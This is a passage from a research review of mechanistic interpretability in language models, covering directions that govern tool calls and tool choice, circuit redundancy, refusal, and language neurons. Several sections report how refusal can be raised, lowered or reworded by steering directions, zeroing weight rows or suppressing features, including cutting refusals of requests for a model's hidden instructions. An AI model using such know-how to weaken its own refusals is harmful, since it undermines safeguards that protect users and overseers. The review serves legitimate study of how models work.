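Several later components respond to the tool-call vector. Three attention heads in layers 29 and 33 attend more to the call template on execution prompts and raise the tool-call logit. One of them contributed 24.6 to this logit on execution prompts and 11.1 on analysis prompts. When Gong and colleagues added the vector at layer 24 on analysis prompts, that head's contribution rose to 24.4. Setting one learned feature in MLP layer 34 to its value from the execution prompt produced calls on 37 per cent of analysis prompts, nearly as many as replacing the whole layer's output (41 per cent).

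The team also searched for a circuit, and the results show why a direction might be a better unit than a set of components. Copying the outputs of 18 selected components from the execution run into the analysis run restored the full difference in score, but random sets of 18 components restored 98 per cent of it. Because so many components carry the decision, the success of one set is weak evidence that its members are special.

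The circuit looked much larger when only the selected connections could carry information from the execution prompt. When the team ranked connections with EAP-IG, a circuit with 2,000 of them had a faithfulness of about zero, even though it included all 18 selected components. Faithfulness reached 0.81 only with 100,000 connections among 1,075 components. EAP-IG can pick unnecessarily large circuits, so a better search might need fewer connections. Even so, the team found no small circuit that could reproduce the decision, although one vector controls it.

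### When the coordinate is not enough

In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) found a similar direction without using pairs of verbs. They ranked a few thousand questions by how likely the model was to open a tool call, then took the average state for the highest-ranked questions and subtracted the average for the lowest-ranked. In five models, subtracting twice this vector reduced the call rate to zero. Adding twice the vector raised the rate to 100 per cent in four models and from 7 to 82 per cent in Qwen3-4B.

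The direction came from prompts that offered a search engine, a calculator and a programming tool, but it also worked for six other tools, including translation and email. For five of the six, subtracting it lowered the probability of a call more than subtracting a vector built for that tool. Adding the direction mostly did not change which tool was called. In Qwen3-4B, all the calls on factual questions still went to the search engine, and 99 per cent of those on arithmetic questions went to the calculator. Whether to call a tool and which tool to call therefore seem to be partly separate decisions.

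The researchers also fixed the coordinate at a chosen value instead of adding the vector. In Gemma-4-E4B, moving this value from two standard deviations below the average to three above it raised the call rate from 1 to 100 per cent. In Qwen3-4B, the same change raised the call rate only from 1 to 16 per cent, compared with the 82 per cent reached by adding the vector.

Chen, Siu and colleagues suggest that fixing the coordinate erases differences between questions, while adding a vector preserves them. If so, the decision in Qwen3-4B would depend on the coordinate together with other features of the question. But the comparison may be uneven, because adding twice the vector could move the coordinate further than three standard deviations. Matching the size of the two changes would show how much each explanation contributes.

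Setting the coordinate to zero unexpectedly increased tool calls in both models, from 37 to 90 per cent in Gemma. Removing a direction, like zeroing a head, is not a neutral change. The coordinate's normal value was negative on average, so setting it to zero pushed the models strongly towards calling a tool.

Both teams turned off or bypassed the reasoning that some models write before they answer, so their results do not show whether a model that reasons first makes the decision in the same way.

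### Choosing between tools

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which tool a model chooses once it has begun a call. Their main test offered 15 tools, such as a calculator, a translator and a music player. The prompt ended just before the tool's name, so the next token began the name. For each tool, they averaged the last-position state over two example requests to get a *tool vector*. To steer the model from tool A to tool B, they subtracted A's vector from B's and added 0.7 times the difference to the state for a new request.

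The 15 tools form 210 ordered pairs. In eight instruction-tuned models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering at the last layer made the model name the target tool in 56–78 per cent of the pairs. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1 per cent. The team also tested random vectors of the same length in three of the models, and these made the model name the target in at most three pairs.

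Many of the failures occurred because an intervention at the last layer and last position of the prompt changes only the next token. Four of the tools, including those for weather and news, had names beginning with "get". When steering pushed a weather request towards the news tool, the model wrote "get", as it would have without steering, and then completed the name of the weather tool. Given how the models completed these names, steering could succeed on at most 165 of the 210 pairs, and it succeeded on 161 to 163 in the three strongest models.

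Steering was less reliable with real tools. On three lists of real tools, with newly worded requests, it made the model produce the target tool's full name in 31 to 53 per cent of trials. It never switched the model between the tools for sending an email and sending a message, which have similar vectors.

### A choice of tool or a higher score for its name

Steering at the last layer might work without affecting how the model chooses a tool. The model computes each token's logit by multiplying the final state by a fixed vector for that token, called the token's *output direction*. Adding this vector to the final state directly raises the token's logit. If a tool vector worked only because it resembled the output direction of the tool's name, it would not help explain how the model chooses a tool.

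Wu and colleagues therefore compared the two directions at several layers, using changes of the same size. They also removed the part of the steering direction that lay along the difference between the two names' output directions, then rescaled what remained to the original length. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 210, in which the model named the target.

| Model and layer | Steering direction | Steering direction without the output part | Output direction of the target's name |
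|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 92 | 93 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last layer | 119 | 0 | 136 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 24 | 125 | 113 | 45 |
| Qwen3-4B, last layer | 150 | 3 | 165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 53 | 51 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, last layer | 125 | 0 | 159 |

At the last layer, steering acts like a change to the output scores. The output direction works better there than the steering direction, which fails without the part that resembles the output direction. In the middle layers, the steering direction works better, and removing that part makes little difference. The steering direction must therefore act there through the computation in later layers.

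The team chose these middle layers because the difference between the two methods was largest there, so the choice could exaggerate that difference. But the steering direction also did better at the same layers when the team tested other requests. It still did better when the competing direction was changed to lower the original tool's score as well as raise the target's. With that change, the competing direction reached 22 pairs in Gemma, 49 in Qwen and 9 in Llama.

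Steering shows what happens when researchers add a vector, but a model's states for two ordinary requests might differ in other ways. Wu and colleagues therefore took the actual difference between the states for two requests and patched in only the part along the steering direction. They tested five models, at the 29 layers where patching in the full difference had a substantial effect. The part along the steering direction produced between 30 and 84 per cent of that effect, and the remainder alone produced between 17 and 49 per cent. The steering direction therefore carries a large share of the difference between requests, but other directions carry some of it.

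The components that determine which tool a model chooses seem to differ from those behind the decision to call a tool at all. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, replacing one middle layer's attention output at the last position closed about 40% of the gap between two tools' scores, while replacing the same layer's MLP output closed at most 3%. Gong and colleagues had found that the tool-call vector came mostly from MLPs. On the shared-direction view, this difference matters little, because any component can change an activation's coordinate along a direction.

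### The model's choice or the subject of the request

Researchers can also use tool vectors to predict which tool a model will choose, by finding the vector most similar to the model's current state. This works fairly well, but a high score may only mean that the state reflects the topic of the request. For example, a request to translate a sentence is about translation whether or not the model has chosen the translation tool.

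Wu and colleagues compared the tool vectors with a small text encoder, a separate model that turned each request into a vector without seeing the list of tools or the language model's activations. The encoder identified the right tool 75 per cent of the time on a benchmark where each request came with ten similar tools. The tool vectors' accuracy was 72 per cent in Gemma 3 4B, 43 per cent in Qwen3-4B and 77 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on this task is therefore no evidence that the vectors capture a decision.

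A better test shuffled the list of tools but kept the request the same, which sometimes changed the model's answer. A predictor that used only the request and the set of tools would match the answer from the current order as often as the answer from the other order. In Gemma, the last-layer state matched the answer from the current order 172 times and the other answer 75 times. The counts were 76 and 76 in Qwen, and 92 and 80 in Llama. Only Gemma passed by the rule the team had set in advance.

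No model passed at the middle layers, where the steering direction does more than raise a name's score. When the team later repeated the test using the state taken after the answer had started, Qwen passed at its middle layer, but Gemma and Llama still did not. In those two models, the middle-layer vectors may mostly represent what the user is asking for. Adding one could then change which tool the model picks by changing what the request appears to be, and the choice would still happen in later layers.

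## The view that behaviour is spread over redundant parts: refusal

If twenty components each add 0.5 to a coordinate that must exceed 5, as in the tool-call example, any eleven are enough. There are 167,960 such sets of eleven. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit will return one of them, and the same search with other prompts could return a different one that works just as well.

According to the redundancy view, several sets of parts in a real model can each produce the same behaviour. A circuit that passes the usual tests would then be one of many, and would look unique only because researchers stopped searching when they found it. The strongest form of the view adds that these sets may work in different ways. Refusal is a good test case because models decline requests for many reasons, yet Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction controls whether they do.

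### How many circuits fit one behaviour

Researchers can check every possible circuit only in very small networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every subset of the network by itself, and 85 of them computed the function perfectly. They found an average of 536 consistent ways to read each of these circuits as a sequence of logic gates, such as AND and OR. Most of the resulting explanations contradict one another.

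The median number of explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five. The number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once. Language models are much larger than these networks but also use their parts for many more tasks, so it is hard to extrapolate these results to them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

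*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tests the idea in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. It uses questions that take two steps to answer, for example from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, the study selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they had on a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate one, in this case Simba. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer for 28 of 32 questions, while doing the same with 12 random neurons never did.

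Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so the researchers could test them all. The smallest subset that changed the preference contained between one and eight neurons. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model only slightly preferred the right answer, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it was more confident. This is probably because a slight preference takes fewer neurons to change, so more separate subsets can do it. The researchers chose the cutoff between these two groups after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirming.

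Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different circuits for copying a sequence can use the same mechanism. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers either to copy a token from the prompt or to recall a memorised pairing, depending on a cue. The tests correctly showed that the circuits for these two tasks did different things.

A circuit that is not unique may still be enough, depending on what it is used for. A developer who wants to strengthen refusal needs only one set of parts that works, but an auditor who wants to know everything that could cause or prevent a refusal needs to find the other sets too.

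### Which components write refusal

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured which components push the residual stream towards refusal in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. The measurements came from layer 16 at the end of the prompt.

MLP layers supplied 38 per cent of what the components wrote along the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson also scored how specifically each attention head wrote along it. The leading head accounted for 11.7 per cent of the total score, the top ten for 45 per cent and the top 67 for 80 per cent. One of the top ten pushed against refusal. None of the ten mainly carried information about harm or morality, so they do not seem to copy a judgement already computed earlier in the prompt.

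These results show that many components contribute to refusal, but not that they are redundant. In the example with twenty components, the coordinate reaches 10. If the model refused only above 9.8, removing any one component would stop the refusal, even though each contributes just a twentieth of the total. To show redundancy, researchers have to find different sets of components that can each produce the behaviour.

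### Installing refusal through different neurons

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, looked for such sets by making models refuse more often. They worked with rows of weight matrices, where each row computes one number inside an attention or MLP step. They used attribution to find rows that favoured openings such as "Sure" over openings such as "Unfortunately" more strongly on harmful prompts than on similar harmless ones. They ranked rows lower if they were important for ordinary text, then set the highest-ranked rows to zero.

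In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing the chosen rows raised refusal of harmful requests about hate and crime from at most 49 per cent to between 82 and 95 per cent. The edited models refused at most 8 per cent of the matching harmless requests. To check that the choice of rows mattered, and not just the choice of layers, the team also zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer. In that test, the models refused 27 per cent of hate requests and 26 per cent of crime requests with random rows zeroed, compared with 81 and 93 per cent with the chosen rows zeroed.

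The team selected rows with two attribution methods, integrated gradients and a form of relevance propagation. Only 3 to 6 per cent of the rows in either method's top 1 per cent were in both, in every harm category and all four models tested. Yet the team could install refusal using the rows from either method.

This is the most direct evidence that different parts can produce refusal, but the two lists overlap, so the shared rows could account for a disproportionate share of the effect. Eswar and colleagues also did not test necessity. They showed that removing certain rows makes a model refuse, which may reveal what normally suppresses refusal rather than what normally causes it.

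The edits also raised refusals on a set of harmless requests that merely look dangerous, from 30 per cent to between 57 and 88 per cent. The edits for hate and crime lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. For medical and legal requests, the team had to zero so many rows that some edited models could hardly solve the mathematics problems.

Zeroing a part is also a risky way to identify what it does. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* describes 12 neurons whose removal cut a model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent. Replacing their values with those from questions about other countries had almost no effect. The model relied on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, which showed no sign of carrying information about the particular country. Some of the rows that Eswar and colleagues removed could also supply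 a nearly constant signal.

### Stable rankings can be wrong

When methods choose different rows, a researcher might prefer the one that ranks rows most consistently. Eswar and colleagues tested this idea by ranking rows with samples of 8 and 128 texts. They then removed the 30 per cent of rows that each method ranked least important and measured *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. A correlation of 1 means the two samples gave the same ranking.

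| How the method ranks rows | Correlation between rankings | Perplexity after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size combined with input size | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |
| Both attribution methods combined | 0.945 | 66 |

The two most consistent methods were by far the worst at finding rows that the model didn't need. A row's average activation changes little from one sample to the next, whether or not later layers use it. In the refusal test, zeroing the rows selected by average activation reduced refusal of hateful requests from 49 to 12 per cent, although the aim was to increase it.

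### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The parts that affect refusal may also have different functions. One step could detect that a request is harmful, and another could determine whether the model refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for these steps at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with fixed tokens that chat software adds before the reply.

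The most informative prompts were those the model got wrong, by accepting a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. At the end of the instruction, the activations for these prompts resembled those for other requests in the same category, harmful or harmless. At the end of the whole prompt, they resembled those for other requests that the model had likewise accepted or refused. So activations at the first position mainly reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the second mainly reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

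Adding either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusal rates alone cannot distinguish the two. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answered "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change this answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally did not.

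The first result is the stronger evidence, because if the harmfulness direction merely promoted refusal words, it should have made "No" more likely. The second result is harder to interpret, because "No" is both the correct answer and the kind of word a refusal direction might promote. Zhao and colleagues accept that their refusal direction may work partly by eliciting such words.

To find out which information the refusal step uses, Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between paired requests, such as planning to embezzle an employer's money and planning to manage it honestly. Some patches included only a few directions that represent moral content. Increasing the number of these directions from 1 to 16 raised their share of the full patch's effect on the model's moral judgement from 5 to 66 per cent. Their share of the full patch's effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter, close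 to the 33 per cent that a single harm direction produced.

This suggests that refusal in OLMo-3 depends more on a signal of harm than on the model's wider moral judgement. However, the experiment used only 42 pairs for refusal, and the uncertainty range for the difference between the two shares included zero. It also measured shifts in the model's internal coordinates, not in its replies. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, moral directions accounted for 85 per cent of the effect on refusal and 79 per cent of the effect on judgement. Different models may therefore use different information to reach the same decision.

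### Several directions for refusal

Researchers have also found more than one direction that controls the decision to refuse. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for such directions, instead of averaging activations over harmful and harmless prompts. They found *cones* of up to five dimensions in which every direction affects refusal. A cone consists of all the combinations

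c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + … + cₙbₙ

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular directions and none of the numbers c₁ to cₙ is negative.

A model can have a cone of refusal directions even if it has only one mechanism for refusal. For example, if later layers respond only to x + y, the sum of two coordinates, then increasing x, y or any mixture of them makes refusal more likely. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore applied a stricter test, checking whether an intervention on one direction leaves the model's use of another unaffected across layers. They found several refusal directions that passed. These directions carry separate signals, though the signals could still contribute to one later decision.

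In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared directions for 11 categories of request. Some requests were harmful, while others were incomplete or asked for something the model cannot do. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Directions for the safety categories were more similar to each other than to the direction for incomplete requests.

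Adding almost any of these directions made the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one control over whether a model refuses and differ mainly in how they make it refuse. However, most of the reported refusal rates were close to 100 per cent, so this test could show little difference between the directions. But in another experiment, when Joad and colleagues suppressed the direction for safety refusals, models still declined about 30 to 50 per cent of the non-safety requests, so these refusals must partly depend on something other than that direction.

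Joad and colleagues found a small core of sparse autoencoder features that were active across categories, and many more that were active in only one or a few. Both results could then be true, because different directions could produce similar refusal rates through the shared core while the other features affect the wording.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested how suppressing features affects wording in Gemma-2-9B. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as requests for its hidden instructions. Suppressing 250 features associated with one category mostly affected refusals in that category. When they suppressed the self-reference features, refusals of questions about the model fell from 100 to 35 per cent, while refusals of harmful requests fell only to 95 per cent. A separate grader found that many of the responses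 that no longer counted as refusals were evasive, so the model still disclosed little.

They also added the direction for harmful requests while the model was declining questions about itself. The model still refused, but its use of words about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size gave at most 2.2. Each comparison used only 10 to 20 prompts per category, but the wording changed in all ten prompts tested at the highest strength.

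### Refusing from ignorance

A model may also refuse because it does not know the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared this with refusal on safety grounds in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, one prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and another for a real private individual's. The other two differed by a few words, so that the model could properly answer them.

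For each kind of refusal, the team subtracted the average activations for the answerable prompts from those for the refused ones to get a direction. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in the six models tested. The team also reports that 92 to 95 per cent of each direction's length lies along the line midway between them, but this follows from the cosine similarity, so it is not separate evidence.

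Probes transferred better in one direction than the other. A probe trained to recognise safety refusals identified refusals due to ignorance with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy. A probe trained on refusals due to ignorance reached only 58 to 63 per cent on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50. One explanation is that the safety probe learned a general signal of refusal, while the other probe relied more on signs that the model lacked knowledge.

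The two kinds of refusal differed most in the upper layers. Son and colleagues therefore suggest that a model first determines whether to refuse and then specifies the reason. This fits the finding that steering can change the wording of a refusal without changing the decision. But probes and similarity measurements cannot establish this order.

### Many writers and a narrow point

Researchers who look for compact mechanisms can accept that many components contribute to refusal. In their view, these components may still all affect the reply through a few directions in the model's activations. Different sets of neurons would then be interchangeable because they change the activations along the same directions.

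Reblitz-Richardson found such a point at the end of the prompt. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the variances of the activations along their principal axes, the effective number of dimensions is

(s₁ + s₂ + …)² / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

For example, if the activations vary equally along ten axes and not at all along the others, the result is 10. The result was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models at the last token before the reply, and above 33 at tokens within the request in the three models with comparable figures. OLMo-3's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so activations at the end of the prompt vary in very few of them.

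This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The last token before the reply is the same in every prompt, which could make the activations there more uniform. Low variation at that position also doesn't mean that the reply depends on it alone, because attention heads in later layers can still bring in information from the request.

A test on OLMo-3 shows how hard it is to confirm that the decision to refuse depends on one coordinate. Setting the coordinate along the refusal direction to zero in layer 16 changed the outcome for 50 of 100 harmful requests, while doing the same along random directions changed none. The model switched to refusing in 33 of the 50 cases and to complying in 17. This might mean that the decision also depends on other directions. But the tool-call experiments showed that zero is not a neutral value, so setting the coordinate to zero could raise it for some requests and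 lower it for others.

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer evidence for a compact circuit. They used EAP-IG to select MLP neurons that affect refusal, then trained only those neurons' output weights to strengthen refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refusal of requests about crime rose from 42 to 84 per cent, while refusal of harmless requests rose only from 1.2 to 2.6 per cent. When they changed the MLP output weights without first selecting neurons, the model refused a similar share of the harmful requests but 15.4 per cent of the harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B, selecting neurons made little difference to how often the model refused harmless requests about the same topic (5.0 against 5.8 per cent).

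The selected neurons overlapped substantially between categories of harm, which supports the idea of a shared core. But the circuit is compact only relative to the whole model, since the team selected 15 or 20 per cent of the MLP neurons, or roughly 70,000 to 90,000 in Llama-3.1-8B. As with edits to stored facts, a successful change shows where someone can alter the behaviour, but doesn't show where the model normally produces it.

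The evidence for redundancy is therefore stronger for the components that write refusal than for the decision itself. Separate sets of neurons can install refusal, but they may all change the same few coordinates. To test this, researchers could adapt Gong and colleagues' experiment on tool calls. They would disturb many of the components that write refusal, restore only the coordinates at the narrow point, and check whether the original decisions return.

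## Does selective activity show that a neuron matters? Language choice

When Eswar and colleagues chose rows by average activation and zeroed them, a model refused less, the opposite of what they wanted. But researchers often look for "language neurons" by activity, such as neurons that are active on Vietnamese text and quiet on everything else. Experiments disagree on whether a model needs such neurons for the language they respond to, partly because some measure how well a model handles a language and others measure which language it writes in.

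### The LAPE score

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a score that many later studies use, *language activation probability entropy* (LAPE). They run a model on text in several languages and count a neuron as active on a token if its activation is above zero. Let pₖ be the share of tokens in language k on which the neuron is active. Dividing each pₖ by the sum over all the languages gives shares qₖ that add up to 1. The score is

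LAPE = −Σ qₖ log qₖ

Suppose a neuron is active on 54 per cent of Vietnamese tokens and on 3 per cent each of English and Chinese tokens. Its q values are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and its score is 0.39. A neuron that is equally active in all three languages scores 1.10, the maximum for three languages. A low score means a neuron's activity is concentrated in few languages.

Tang and colleagues kept the lowest-scoring 1 per cent of neurons. They also required each neuron to be active on a minimum share of tokens in at least one language (51.5 per cent in the largest LLaMA-2 model). *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that the results depend heavily on such thresholds.

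Zeroing the neurons for one language raised perplexity mostly in that language. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, a grader gave answers to Chinese questions 4.30 out of 10 with no neurons zeroed, 4.18 with random neurons zeroed and 2.46 with the Chinese neurons zeroed. With the Chinese neurons zeroed, the model answered one question in simplified Chinese, about climbing Everest, in a mix of traditional characters and English sentences. Such an answer would get a low grade whether the model had lost some of its Chinese or had only begun to favour English.

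A low score also doesn't show what the neuron responds to. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compared text in its usual script with the same text in Latin letters. Of the neurons that LAPE selected for either version in a small Llama model, typically less than 30 per cent were selected for both. Shuffling the words in each sentence changed the selection less. For languages with distinctive scripts, the overlap between the original and shuffled text often exceeded 70 per cent. Many "Hindi neurons" may therefore respond to Hindi's usual script.

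### Zeroing language neurons in LLaMA2-7B

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, tested whether LLaMA2-7B depends on its LAPE neurons. They zeroed the neurons for one language at a time and measured accuracy on multiple-choice tests in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. They also proposed their own method, CRANE, which uses relevance propagation to estimate each neuron's relevance to the model's predictions. It selects neurons whose relevance in one language is usually close to its average but occasionally extreme. The table gives some of the results, including two for random neuron sets of the same size.

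| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4579 | 0.3470 | 0.3722 | – |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 0.4553 | 0.3380 | 0.3833 | 0.0000 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 0.4589 | 0.3410 | 0.3778 | 0.0337 |
| CRANE, English | 0.3483 | 0.2801 | 0.2811 | 0.3328 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 0.3517 | 0.2816 | 0.2233 | 0.4747 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 0.4366 | 0.3314 | 0.3344 | 0.0779 |
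| Random, compared with Vietnamese | 0.4486 | 0.3269 | 0.3600 | 0.0603 |
| Random, compared with Chinese | 0.4375 | 0.3165 | 0.3600 | 0.1531 |

The last column is Le and Li's measure of language-specific damage. Let d be the drop in accuracy in the target language, o the largest drop in any other language, and s the normal accuracy in the target language. Then

precision = d / (d + o)

recall = d / s

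LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Zeroing CRANE's Vietnamese neurons lowered Vietnamese accuracy from 0.3722 to 0.2233, a drop of 0.1489. The largest drop in any other language was 0.1062, in English, from 0.4579 to 0.3517. Precision is therefore 0.1489/(0.1489 + 0.1062) = 0.584, recall is 0.1489/0.3722 = 0.400, and the score is about 0.475.

This score is much better than LAPE's zero, but it is weak evidence that the neurons are specific to Vietnamese. If English accuracy had fallen by the same 0.1489, precision would have been 0.5 and the score would still have been 0.44. With no damage to the other languages, the score would have been 0.57. Most of the score therefore reflects the amount of damage to Vietnamese, which was severe, since guessing would give about 0.25. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons also lowered English accuracy almost as much as zeroing the English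 neurons did (0.106 against 0.110).

For Chinese, CRANE did worse than chance selection. The neurons it selected lowered Vietnamese accuracy by 0.038 and Chinese accuracy by only 0.016, and the random neurons had a higher score (0.1531 against 0.0779). When a grader judged written answers, however, CRANE scored 0.458 for Chinese and only 0.132 for Vietnamese. Le and Li thus found neurons that the model needs, but did not consistently show that it needs them for one language in particular.

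Their negative result for LAPE is clearer on these tests. Zeroing the Vietnamese LAPE neurons slightly raised Vietnamese accuracy, while zeroing random neurons lowered it. However, they tested only one model, and its normal accuracy in Chinese and Vietnamese was already close to guessing, so it could not fall much.

### Where selective neurons do matter

Later experiments found larger effects. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tested LAPE neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by setting them to their average activation in the other languages. Accuracy on a reading test fell by 2.75 percentage points in the target language and by 0.07 in the others. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 6.96 and 0.88 points, respectively.

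Only some of the selectively active neurons had much effect. The study measured *loss*, the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. Of LAPE's 4,587 neurons, 989 also passed a stricter test that compared their full range of activations across languages. Changing those 989 raised the loss in the target language by an average of 0.27, while changing the other 3,598 raised it by 0.10.

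Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, also chose neurons by activity, but measured it by the size of each neuron's activations instead of how often they were positive. They compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code in three instruction-tuned models. For each category, they zeroed the 2 per cent of neurons whose activity was most concentrated in it. Compared with zeroing random neurons, this raised the loss in that category by an average of 1.82 to 3.37, depending on the model. The average change in the other categories was at most 0.06.

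The effect was largest for Chinese in Mistral-7B, where the loss rose by 8.58, so the model typically gave the next Chinese token a probability more than 5,000 times lower than it did with random neurons zeroed. The loss on English text rose by only 0.013.

These results show that neurons chosen by activity can be necessary for predicting text in a language. They don't necessarily contradict Le and Li, who used a different model, a different way of choosing neurons and a different measure. A model has to give high probability to Chinese words to predict Chinese text, but not to pick an option in a multiple-choice question. Armstrong and colleagues found the Spanish and Chinese neurons mostly in the final layers, so many of these neurons may help the model write a language without being needed to understand it.

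Knowing which kind of text a neuron responds to most is also not enough to know what it does. When Armstrong and colleagues zeroed the code neurons, accuracy on mathematics problems written in English fell 16 to 24 percentage points more than when they zeroed random neurons. Zeroing the English neurons lowered accuracy by 13 points in one model and changed it by no more than 2 in the others.

### Answering in the wrong language

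A model can understand a German question and answer it correctly, but write the answer in English. Multiple-choice tests cannot detect this error, and loss on German text mixes the model's ability in German with its choice of language. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) studied the error directly in Llama3-8B. Given prompts in 14 languages other than English, the model wrote on average only 36 per cent of its lines in the language of the prompt, and most of the rest in English.

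Nie and colleagues found the first token at which each reply switched to the wrong language. They replaced it with the token that a version of the model with extra multilingual training would have produced, then let the original model continue. For German, this change raised the share of lines in the right language from 23 to 62 per cent.

To see where the switch arises, the researchers converted the residual stream at each layer into a list of likely next tokens. English tokens ranked highest in the early and middle layers, whether or not the model went on to use the right language. In the last few layers, tokens in the right language overtook the English ones in successful replies but not in failed ones. This comparison shows where the choice becomes visible in the token rankings, but an earlier component could have caused the difference.

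Nie and colleagues then scored neurons by how much each one's output directly raised the log probability of the wrong-language token. The highest-scoring neurons were in the last layers, but the score favours late layers because it ignores effects that pass through later components. Intervening on the neurons gave better evidence. The table shows the average share of lines in the right language after they zeroed 100 neurons, chosen in different ways.

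| How they chose the neurons | Lines in the right language |
|---|---|
| No neurons zeroed | 36% |
| Most often among the 300 highest-scoring | 36% |
| Highest total score | 67% |
| Largest fall in score after multilingual training | 78% |

Removing the last set of neurons often prevents the switch to English, so they help to cause it. Removing them lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points on a test of inference and 0.2 on a test of sentiment, so the effect was fairly specific to the choice of language. The effect was uneven, however, and in Korean the share of lines in the right language rose only from 24 to 40 per cent.

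### Steering the choice with many neurons

LAPE neurons can also affect this choice. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages. They tried to make it answer in another language by adding that language's average activations to its LAPE neurons. This worked in 31 per cent of trials. Also switching off the neurons for the question's language raised the rate to 42 per cent, and using more neurons for each language raised it further, to 55 per cent.

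Choosing a language seems to involve many neurons. Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of the same model for the opposites of six words, such as "hot", in nine languages. They found hundreds of neurons whose attribution scores distinguished one language from the others, most concentrated in the final layers. None of them controlled the output language by itself. In the state-capital questions, by contrast, changing one neuron could switch the answer from a city to a state.

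English was unusually hard to switch off. When Gurgurov and colleagues disabled the English neurons, the model answered a few English questions in Spanish, French or Russian. Some replies stayed in English even after they disabled the neurons for several languages. They attribute the persistence of English to the model's strong prior bias towards it. But LAPE selected only 61 English neurons, compared with 681 for Chinese, and may have missed others.

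### Neurons that are never "active"

LAPE counts a neuron as active only when its activation is positive. In Llama models, the activation function x·σ(x) can also give negative values, down to about −0.28. A neuron whose activation stays near −0.05 on English text and near −0.2 on text in other languages would therefore count as inactive in every language, even though its activation distinguishes English from the rest.

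*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* finds such neurons by comparing the whole distribution of activations in each pair of languages. If f and g are the two distributions, their overlap is

∫ min(f(a), g(a)) da

An overlap of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means they share no values. The method selects a neuron if its activations in one language, or a small group of languages, overlap little with those in the others. Between 63 and 72 per cent of the English neurons it selected had a negative average activation on English text.

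The study tested the neurons' effect by trying to switch Llama-3.1-8B between English and six other languages. It set neurons for the original language to their average activation in other languages, and neurons for the target language to their average activation in that language. The table shows how often the model then wrote in the target language for each choice of English neurons.

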